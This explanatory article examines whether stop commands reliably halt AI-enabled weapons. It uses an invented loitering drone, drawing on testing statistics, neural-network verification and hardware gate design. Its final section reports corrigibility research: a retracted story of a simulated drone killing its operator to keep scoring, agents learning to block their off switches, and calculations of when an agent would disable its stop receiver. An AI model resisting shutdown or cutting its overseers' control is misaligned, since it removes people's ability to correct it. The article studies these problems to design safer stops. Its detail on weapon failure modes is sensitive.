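# Killswitches for AI-enabled weapons: whether a learned model can be trusted to obey a stop command

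## What a killswitch in a weapon is and what it has to withstand

A killswitch in a weapon is any means of stopping its attack after someone has activated the weapon. Examples include a button that holds a gun's fire, a radio command that turns a drone away from its target, and a small charge that destroys a missile in the air. Range crews were blowing up stray rockets by radio long before anyone put a neural network in a missile. Some weapons now use software that was trained rather than written rule by rule to find the target, pick it or steer towards it. Whether a stop command still works in such a weapon depends a good deal on where that software sits and what the command has to pass through.

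### Autonomous weapons and learned models

Definitions usually start from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input (to engage a target is to attack it). According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses almost the same definition and adds that the weapon's sensors register heat, shape, speed or movement, and its software compares the readings with a predefined target profile. Delegates to the arms-control talks in Geneva have negotiated their own characterisation.

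Under the department's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes on a tank over the last kilometre is semi-autonomous if a person picked that tank. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is a class rather than a specific group. The two weapons could have the same airframe, camera and software. The department calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

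Others describe human control in terms of a loop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says a human is in the loop if the machine waits for approval before each action, on the loop if it continues unless the human halts it, and out of the loop if the human cannot supervise it or step in. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security) roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised, and warns that people often use the many terms for human control interchangeably. These labels matter less for a killswitch than for the law, because a semi-autonomous munition, like an autonomous one, may fly without human control after launch, and its operator may have just as good a reason to call it back.

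A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image-matching in weapons is older than such models. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), note that the Tomahawk cruise missile compared camera pictures with stored scenes in the 1980s. Engineers wrote the rules for that comparison themselves. To train a neural network to recognise a tank, developers instead supply many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like.

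The drawback is that nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will output for a picture unlike any in its training. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on image classifiers that generally performed about as well as people. When shown patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines, the classifiers labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Networks have improved a great deal since then, but an engineer still can't tell from good average performance which inputs will produce bad outputs.

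### Where the models sit in today's weapons

Many of these systems are in daily use in Ukraine. In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that its forces use to strike targets, and maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the current state "task-level autonomy", in which the models do separate jobs.

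One job is recognition, finding vehicles or people in video. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, onboard recognition now works at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier.

Another is navigation. A long-range drone can hold its route without GPS by photographing the roads and rivers below it and matching them against satellite images loaded before take-off (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

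Terminal guidance, the steering in the last stretch before impact, matters most for a killswitch. DroneXL, in *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), compares it to a camera's autofocus: the pilot selects a target over the video link, and the drone keeps its lock after jamming breaks the link. Kyiv Post reports that one such module, made by TAF Drones, tracks stationary targets from up to 500 metres. The company advertised that it would guide the drone to strike "Alone. Without you." Armies have a strong reason to buy this technology. CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. But terminal guidance lets an attack continue when no radio signal can reach the drone, and stop commands are usually sent by radio.

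Most of these models are small. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train them on small datasets to run on cheap chips, and sell them as modules that fit a racing-style drone, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes the Ghost Dragon, a quadcopter that runs its navigation network on a 1-gigahertz Arm processor, which is modest even for a phone.

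A typical vision network used for guidance takes in an image and outputs a box around an object, with a score attached. Ordinary code then turns the box's position into commands for the motors or fins. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the system compares images and corrects the flight path without understanding the situation as an operator would. It has no goals of its own, no concept of its own future and nothing that would count as a wish to continue, so it won't deliberately refuse a stop command. It can still fail to stop if nobody connected the stop command to it, or if it keeps outputting steering corrections and nothing downstream discards them.

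Language models, by contrast, are used in the command systems that process intelligence and propose targets. The largest American one is the Maven Smart System, which has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the core of the version that American forces used against Iran from 28 February 2026. It reports that Maven produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day and that people decided whether to fire. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official insisted that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Stopping the model in a system like this means discarding a proposal before someone acts on it, and has no effect on a missile already in the air.

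The boundary between these jobs is moving. At least one Russian drone, which hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, appears to have picked its exact target itself.

### An example drone and the five steps of a stop

An invented weapon, the Plover, will serve as an example. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air before it strikes. The Plover is a small propeller aircraft that weighs 8 kg, carries a 2 kg warhead, circles over an area for up to 40 minutes and destroys itself when it strikes. It has a camera, a radio and two computers. The vision computer runs a learned model that recognises and tracks vehicles. The autopilot runs ordinary code and moves the fins. A separate fuze sets off the warhead.

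In the Plover's normal mode, the operator watches the video, marks a vehicle and presses "attack". The Plover then dives at the vehicle from about 1 km away at 50 metres per second, hitting it about 20 seconds later. If the radio link drops, the Plover continues the attack. In its search mode, the operator draws a box on a map, and the Plover attacks the first armoured vehicle the model recognises inside it. This second mode makes the Plover an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

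The operator also has a stop button. The stop channel is the whole path from the person who wants to stop the attack to the part of the weapon that has to act. It has five steps.

1. A person sees the need. The operator notices that the vehicle is an ambulance, or a commander somewhere else hears of a ceasefire.
2. Someone sends the command. The ground station turns a button press into a radio message, along with whatever code proves that the message is genuine.
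3. The Plover receives it. Distance, hills or jamming can prevent this. A weapon that no longer receives its operator's signals is in link loss.
4. Something on board interprets it. A processor has to recognise the message as a stop and turn it into an instruction, such as "climb" or "open the firing circuit".
5. The flight or firing hardware acts on it. The fins move, or the motor stops, or the fuze disarms. A seized fin motor can defeat flawless software here.

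Noticing that a weapon has gone wrong is the first step in stopping it, and can be harder than it seems. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered into a pile of debris at the last minute. If people had been beside the debris, an operator would have had very little time to notice the change, let alone react to it. Scharre points out more generally that a person on the loop needs time to understand that a system has gone wrong before deciding what to do.

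If each of the five steps worked 99 times in 100 and their failures were independent, the whole channel would work about 95 times in 100 (0.99 to the fifth power). In practice the failures are related. The Plover's video and its stop command travel over the same radio, so a jammer that cuts off the operator's video also blocks the command. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables two safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

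The learned model may be involved in the fourth step, depending on how the Plover is wired. The radio could pass the stop to the vision computer, which would then signal the autopilot to break off. Or it could pass the stop directly to the autopilot or the fuze, bypassing the vision computer. The two versions look the same to the operator.

### Kinds of stop, and what counts as safe

"Stop" can mean several things. Withholding fire keeps a weapon from shooting while it continues to watch and track. Breaking off abandons an attack already under way. Disarming makes the fuze or firing circuit unable to set off the charge. Cutting power shuts off electricity to the motors, the computers or both. Self-destruction destroys the weapon, and some munitions do this on a timer without any outside command. Air-defence crews use finer distinctions. The American display standard *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)* has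 separate symbols for engage hold, hold fire, cease fire and cease engage. The engage hold symbol is for units that can engage automatically.

Which of these is right depends on the safe state, the condition a weapon should be in once it has stopped. The choice is fairly simple for a gun turret bolted to the ground. If the trigger needs electricity, cutting power leaves the gun loaded but unable to fire. The stop can't recall rounds already in the air, but it keeps the remaining rounds from being fired, so even a late stop is worth having.

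A ground robot with the same turret may be on a slope, where cutting power is safe only if the brakes engage automatically when the current fails. It may also stop next to civilians, or where the enemy can collect it, with its ammunition still on board.

Cutting the Plover's power during its dive does almost nothing, because gravity and momentum still carry it and its live warhead roughly to where it was going. Withholding fire isn't an option, because the drone itself is the munition. Disarming the warhead helps a lot, but 8 kg still arrives at 50 metres per second, which is enough to kill a person, and an unexploded charge may be left on the ground. Breaking off the attack is best while the drone is high enough. A Plover that pulls out of a 60-degree dive at three times the force of gravity loses some 40 metres before it levels off, so in about the last second it cannot avoid the ground.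 Self-destruction high up scatters fragments over whoever is below, and lower down it may do much the same harm as the attack. The right response to the same button press therefore changes during those 20 seconds, and a designer has to decide in advance what the weapon will do at each height.

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before someone corrects it. It grows with the delay before correction, the rate of attack, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach. One Plover can make only one mistake, but Scharre also points out that identical weapons share the same software flaws, so a commander with 200 Plovers in the air has to allow for a flaw appearing in all of them.

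### Cannot be overridden by whom?

Manufacturers and campaigners sometimes ask for a killswitch that "cannot be overridden". The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies which of four possible parties must be unable to override it.

The first is the model. In the Plover, this would mean that the vision computer's steering corrections still reach the fins after the operator has pressed stop. Bad wiring could cause this without any intention on the model's part. A language model in control might also take the stop command into account when working out what to do.

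A killswitch may also have to withstand the weapon's own operators. A crew might switch off the stop function before launch because it has spoiled earlier attacks, or cancel a stop that a commander has sent. Whether a crew should be able to do either depends on who has authority over whom, and armies could reasonably differ on that.

An enemy may want to block a genuine stop command or send a false one. False signals are already a tactic in this war. IEEE Spectrum mentions spoofing attacks that feed a drone an altitude far above its real one to make it destroy itself.

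The last possible threat is the supplier of the chips, software or communications service. A supplier might keep a hidden way in, or withdraw a service that the stop channel needs. The U.S. Department of Defense lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming, enemy cyber-attack, coding errors and human error.

A design that protects the stop command from one of these parties can expose it to another. If engineers make the Plover abort whenever it loses its link, jamming can no longer block the stop. But an enemy with a jammer can then call off every Plover within range, and the drone can no longer attack through jamming, which is why its buyers wanted the vision computer. If the engineers instead guard against forged stops by having the drone check a cryptographic code, it will reject a real stop when the message is damaged or the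 key has expired. The department's definition of failure allows for such trade-offs. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

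## Why a stop command that passes through a learned model carries no guarantee

Engineers could connect the Plover's stop button to the rest of the weapon in three ways, and what they can promise about the button depends mostly on which they choose.

Developers could treat the stop command as an input to the network. The radio sends the message to the vision computer, which feeds it to the network alongside the camera image, as 0 for "carry on" or 1 for "stop". Developers train the network on examples in which a 1 is paired with breaking off the attack, and they expect the same response in flight.

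Designers could add a software check, an ordinary program that runs on the same computer as the network and reads every output before it goes to the fins or the fuze. Once a stop command has arrived, the program discards those outputs.

Or they could build a gate, a separate circuit on the wire that carries the firing signal to the fuze. The gate has its own connection to the radio. After a stop command, it blocks the firing signal, whatever the vision computer outputs.

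### Stop as an input to the network

A toy calculation shows what training on such examples does and doesn't achieve. Suppose the last step of the network adds up a score, and the Plover continues its attack whenever the score is above zero:

score = 4 × (evidence of a target) − 6 × (stop)

The training procedure, not a person, set the 4 and the 6, because they gave the right answers on the training examples. If the evidence in those examples never exceeded 1.2, the highest score with the stop pressed was 4 × 1.2 − 6 = −1.2, so the Plover broke off every time.

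Later, the camera picks up an armoured vehicle against fresh snow, unlike anything in the training pictures, and the evidence comes out at 1.6. The score is 4 × 1.6 − 6 = 0.4, so the attack continues with the stop pressed. Nothing has malfunctioned. The stop command subtracts 6 from the score, which was enough for the training pictures but not for this one.

An enemy who knows the network could produce the 1.6 on purpose by painting a decoy with a pattern that raises the evidence, so that Plovers keep diving at it even after their operators recognize the decoy and press stop. Retraining can also break the stop by accident. Say the developers improve recognition by adding footage of camouflaged tanks, and the 4 becomes 5.5. A picture with evidence of 1.2 now scores 5.5 × 1.2 − 6 = 0.6, which is high enough for a Plover to dive even with the stop pressed.

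Real networks have thousands or millions of such numbers, and usually no single one represents the stop command, so nobody can spot the problem by reading them. The problem can occur even if the model has no incentive to avoid shutdown. That incentive is a separate concern about models that plan ahead.

Researchers on self-driving cars ran into a milder form of this problem. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), they trained networks to drive from camera images and a driver's command. They warned that when the command was just another input, the network "is not forced to take the commands into account". According to *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019), networks built this way often ignored the command at test time. This is probably because the picture alone usually predicts what a human driver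 did next, so training gives the command little weight. The Plover's training data would have the same bias if most of the recorded dives ran to the end.

The 2017 work addressed this by using the command to switch between separate sub-networks, one for each command. The choice of sub-network is then no longer learned, although each sub-network's driving still is.

More recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take in a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), one of these models, π0.5, turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Instructions that forbid something may be a particular problem. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) varied instructions in several ways, including by negation,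 and every model tested did worse under every kind of variation. Extra training on paraphrased instructions helped one model, but its performance still fell badly.

Other groups have found nearly the opposite fault. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changes of wording made little difference, and further experiments suggested that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) falls in between. It tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and found that both reacted strongly to an empty instruction or to directional words, but comparatively little to abstract rephrasing.

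These results may not contradict one another, since the researchers made different edits and used some different models. Together they suggest that developers can't predict which instructions a network will respond to without trying them. The timing of an instruction may also matter. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions into ten languages and saw success rates drop by 30 to 50% when the instruction wasn't in English. They traced most of the failures to steps of a task where the instruction had a strong influence, and found that it had hardly any at other steps. A stop command that arrived during one of those other steps might do very little.

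These experiments measured whether a robot finished a job, and none of them tested a stop command. The Plover's stop command would also be a single number, so nobody could word it badly. But like the instructions in these experiments, it would be only one of many inputs to the network, and its influence could be weak.

Operators press stop mainly when something looks wrong, often because the model has locked on to the wrong target. This tends to happen with unfamiliar images, which are also the ones on which the model has had the least training in responding to a stop command. A single unfamiliar scene can therefore cause both the bad attack and the failure to call it off, which makes it a common-cause failure.

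### A software check on the same computer

An ordinary line of code such as "if a stop has arrived, send nothing to the fuze" doesn't depend on the picture, and a programmer can read it. It also stays the same when developers retrain the network. But it depends on the computer it runs on, and in a cheap version of the Plover that puts everything on one computer, the check and the network share at least four things.

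One is the processor. Vision networks need a lot of computation for a small chip. If the operating system lets the network finish each picture before running the check, the check runs late, and a diving Plover gets 25 metres closer to its target with every half-second of delay. If the network's software hangs without releasing the processor, the check may never run.

The check and the network also share memory. The computer has to record that a stop has arrived, perhaps as a 1 at some address. A bug in the code that loads camera pictures could make it write past the end of its own area and turn the 1 back into a 0. Many processors can keep programs out of one another's memory, but some of the simplest can't, and an add-on chip that speeds up the network may write to memory directly, bypassing that protection.

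A hard turn can also briefly lower the battery voltage and restart the computer. If the check recorded the stop only in working memory, the restart erases that record and the Plover resumes the attack.

The last is privileges, the permissions that determine what each program may change. Running the vision software with full administrator rights makes cameras and other devices easier to reach, but it also means that a bug in that software, or a malicious file loaded into it, can shut down or rewrite the check. An update meant to replace the network could also overwrite the check.

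The check's position also matters. If the network's outputs go straight to the fuze and the check can only cancel them, a crash in the check leaves the weapon without a stop. Routing every output through the check avoids this, because a crash then keeps all outputs from reaching the fuze.

Engineers can address each of these problems by reserving processor time for the check, write-protecting its memory, storing the stop command where it survives a restart and taking away the network's administrator rights. These measures are worth having, but the stop then depends on every one of them working. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center described a stricter standard. They considered it reasonable to assume that duplicate pieces of hardware fail independently if they sit in separate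 chassis with separate power supplies, electrically isolated from each other and shielded from their surroundings. A program on the network's own computer has none of that separation.

### What testing can prove

A manufacturer might reply that it has tested the stop command thousands of times and it has always worked. Such a record is evidence, and we can use statistics to measure how strong it is.

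Suppose the stop works in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If the tester wants that chance to be no more than 5% for a stop that only just reaches reliability R, then Rⁿ must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For R = 0.999, n comes to 2,995. After that many trials without a failure, a tester can claim a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, because a stop that failed more often than once in a thousand would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the whole series. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. The table also gives the time the trials would take at one every ten minutes, day and night.

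| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 0.999999 | about 3 million | 57 years |

A tester who planned from the start to tolerate one failure would need more trials, about 4,740, to support the same claim of 0.999.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in testing for software that keeps an aircraft flying, where the requirement can be a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

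They also looked at a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 after six bugs were fixed. Extending the line suggested that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

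A killswitch has an easier reliability target than an aircraft's flight controls. It has to work when someone presses it, perhaps once in a flight, and an army might well accept one failure in a thousand presses. Three weeks of trials could support that figure. Butler and Finelli account for rare use, calculating that the expected testing time for a system that receives one input a month falls to 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Even 3 million trials are feasible in simulation, where a hundred computers each running 20-second dives in real time could finish in a week.

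The formula holds only if the trial dives are drawn from the same mix of conditions that the Plover will meet in combat. Suppose 1% of combat dives happen in conditions that the trials never included, such as burning buildings or a new kind of camouflage, and the stop fails in half of those. Then it fails in 5 of every 1,000 combat dives, however many trials it passed, and the tester's claim of at most 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A simulator makes trials easier to run, but its images also differ from what the Plover will see in combat.

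Modest changes in conditions can be enough to make a learned model fail. In *LIBERO-Plus*, moving the camera or starting the robot from a different position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. On a battlefield, the enemy also changes conditions on purpose. An enemy who finds a pattern that makes the network fail will use it as often as possible, so a failure that was one in a million on the test range can become routine within a week.

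The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand dives at the same truck on the same afternoon count as far fewer than three thousand independent trials. Every retraining produces a different network, so if the stop depends on the network, the count of clean trials strictly speaking restarts at zero.

Multiplying failure rates gets around the large numbers only if the failures are independent. If the network fails to respond to a stop once in 1,000 times, and a software check also fails once in 1,000 times, independence would mean that both fail together once in a million times. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. A network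 and a hand-written check differ more from each other than two programs written to one specification do, so they may well share fewer faults, but that doesn't justify assuming a rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli point out that two programs could share a fault that shows up once in ten million hours, which a century of testing would probably miss.

### What formal proof can do

A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody thought to try. Progress in applying formal proof to neural networks has been slow because of how the networks are built.

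Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two cases, a number with 91 digits, and a proof that the network always obeys a stop command has to account for all of them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids most of the work. It guesses values for all the units, repairs the wrong ones one by one, and splits the problem into separate cases only when the repairs keep failing. The researchers tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In the prototype, 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

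For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that when another aircraft was directly ahead, within set limits, the network would never advise that the way was clear. This is the same kind of statement as "if stop, never fire", so such proofs are possible in principle. But one property took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Another search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, which the team planned to fix by retraining. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method can rule out running times that grow extremely fast as networks get larger.

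The tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which each tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

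Those networks have only about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 80% of the questions within 100 seconds each. The people who set the questions had already removed the easiest ones. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Nearly all the properties for image networks are local, meaning that the network's answer won't change if every pixel of one particular picture changes by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier, trained with such proofs in mind, that labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the label is correct and the tool could also prove that changing the pixels by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter it. A passing cloud changes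 a scene by much more than that. When the limit was raised to 8/255, a comparable network labeled 57% of the pictures correctly, and the tool could prove the result for 35%.

Another set of questions concerns a camera that moves slightly. The best tools settled 99% of these questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the diving Plover covers in a fifth of a microsecond.

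The entry closest to the Plover's vision network is an object detector based on YOLOv2. To make it easier to verify, its creators replaced the main part with a much smaller network and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if the detector still finds the same object after small changes to one picture.

A guarantee about stopping would have to hold for every picture the camera could take. The competition includes 12 properties that cover every possible state of a system, in a set of control problems called cersyve, and three tools settled all of them. The networks in that set have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 inputs, and the number of possible pictures of that size has about 740,000 digits.

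Even a successful proof leaves some doubt about the network in use, because computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that inputs very close to the edge of a property can pass or fail depending on numerical details of how the network runs. A proof made on a large server may therefore not carry over exactly to the small chip in a drone.

### The gate

"If stop, never fire" becomes easy to prove once the stop no longer passes through the network. The gate's whole rule is

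fire = model output AND NOT stop

and it has four possible cases.

| Model output | Stop | Does the firing signal reach the fuze? |
|---|---|---|
| hold | off | no |
| fire | off | yes |
| hold | on | no |
| fire | on | no |

Both rows with the stop on end in "no", which is a complete proof that doesn't depend on how the network works. With the gate, the result therefore holds for every picture and every network, including one that an enemy has fooled or one that developers will retrain next month. In this limited sense, the model cannot override the killswitch. If the stop were an input to the network instead, engineers would have to show that one particular network gives the right answer for every picture.

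Engineers at NASA recommended this style of design long before neural networks flew on cheap drones. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, argued for techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible ones that they can only simulate and test. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, added that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the beginning. The Plover's designers can follow this advice and still use the flexible network, as long as they keep it out of the stop channel.

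The gate has to cut off the energy that sets off the charge, so that every route to firing runs through it. A gate on the wire from the vision computer would block only the computer's signal. The Plover's fuze might also contain a switch that closes on impact and sets off the warhead directly, and a gate on that wire would not stop it.

The rule as written also fails if the wire that carries the stop breaks, because the gate then receives no stop signal and lets the weapon fire. The usual fix is to reverse the signal, so that the gate passes the firing signal only while it receives a steady "permitted" voltage. A stop removes that voltage, so a broken wire has the same effect as a stop. The voltage can come from an onboard circuit that the radio message switches off. If it depended on a continuous radio signal instead, anyone with a jammer could disarm the weapon.

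The stop should also latch, meaning it stays on until an authorised person resets it. Otherwise a brief flicker in the signal could re-arm the fuze halfway through a dive. For the same reason, the vision computer must have no connection that lets it reset the latch or reprogram the gate. A gate that takes its settings from that computer is effectively a software check.

Hardware can fail too. An electronic switch can stick in the closed position and pass the firing signal even after a stop command. Putting two switches in series reduces this risk. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being stuck closed, the chance that both are stuck is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. But a bad batch of parts or an overheated circuit board could easily make both fail together.

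The gate can't help if the stop never arrives or arrives too late, if nobody notices the mistake, or if a crew disconnects it before launch. It also doesn't correct the flight path, so a disarmed Plover still crashes near where the network was steering it. To pull out of the dive after a stop, the autopilot must discard the network's steering and move the fins to fly a climb of its own. Engineers can keep the controller for that climb much simpler than the network, an approach known as runtime assurance, but its behaviour in the air depends on speed, height and wind, so a four-row table can't cover it.

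### Conventional software fails too

Critics would be largely right to object that ordinary software is full of bugs too, and that singling out learned models is unfair. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, and so was Littlewood, who concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

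The programs that check networks can also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition for these tools, the one that came fourth overall gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

A learned response to a stop command could be more reliable than a hand-written one. Developers might run the network through millions of simulated stops, while a hurried programmer might leave a mistake in a branch of the code that no one tests. Replacing a network with a large, untidy program would gain very little.

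It helps to make the part that has to work small and simple enough to check completely, which is possible with ordinary logic but not with a vision network. The gate easily meets that standard. The software between the antenna and the gate is harder to check, because it has to receive the radio message, confirm that it is genuine and recognise it as a stop. That may take several thousand lines of code, and a bug in any of them could lose the command. But this code never processes camera images, so engineers can check it without knowing what the battlefield will look like, and they don't have to repeat the check each time developers retrain the network.

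## Whether a model can be trained to accept being stopped

The gate works by keeping the network out of the stop channel. Other researchers study whether developers could build a system that accepts a stop even when it has the means to prevent one. They call this corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible. Most of the work is mathematical and concerns agents, which are systems that choose the action with the highest expected score. When researchers write that an agent "prefers" an option, they mean only that the option scores higher.

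### Why stopping costs an agent points

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London a story about a simulated drone, but he withdrew it within days. He said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept it from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. When trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The story is not evidence about any real drone, but its reasoning can be checked with simple arithmetic.

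Suppose each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids strikes on three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that cuts the link earns 100, minus any points lost to the detour. If the score doesn't count the operator's veto, the drone does better by cutting the link as long as the detour loses it fewer than 30 points, and it needs no survival instinct to do so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

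An agent can also learn through trial and error to prevent people from stopping it, without planning to. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that earns reward for doing its task and occasionally tries a random action. In one trial, it happens to block the way to its stop button. Because nobody can interrupt it, the trial runs longer and earns more reward, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. The robot can learn this without detecting the button.

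Researchers disagree about how common such incentives are. Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most goals is a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat. Several groups have proposed such fixes.

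### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent that leaves its off switch alone because doing so earns it a higher score. In their game, the agent can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The agent's score is the benefit to the human, which the agent doesn't know for certain.

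Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

| Choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for a human who errs at rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 7 − 10e |

Waiting for a perfectly rational human beats acting by 3 points because the human stops the bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting for such a human never scores worse than the other choices, and scores strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

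Real operators make mistakes, so in the last row the human wrongly stops a share e of the good actions and wrongly allows the same share of the bad ones. Waiting is then better than acting only if 7 − 10e is more than 4, so the agent defers only if e is below 0.3.

That 0.3 is also the agent's own chance of being wrong, and with these payoffs the two are always equal. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that is completely certain expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so waiting lowers its expected payoff unless the human never errs, in which case the two payoffs are equal.

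This is a problem for neural networks, which can be very confident and wrong. If an agent had the 99.6% confidence of the fooled image classifiers and treated it as its real chance of being right, it would defer only to an operator who erred less than 0.4% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when humans are imperfect, an agent with no uncertainty about what the human wants disables its off switch.

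Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and adding more made it more likely to defer but less useful. Deferring isn't always right either. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

The guarantee also depends on stop commands giving the agent information about the action, and an enemy who forges them makes that information less reliable. If forged commands stop a share f of the good attacks, and the operator is otherwise perfect, waiting yields 7 − 7f. Once f passes about 43%, an agent of this kind scores higher by disabling its receiver.

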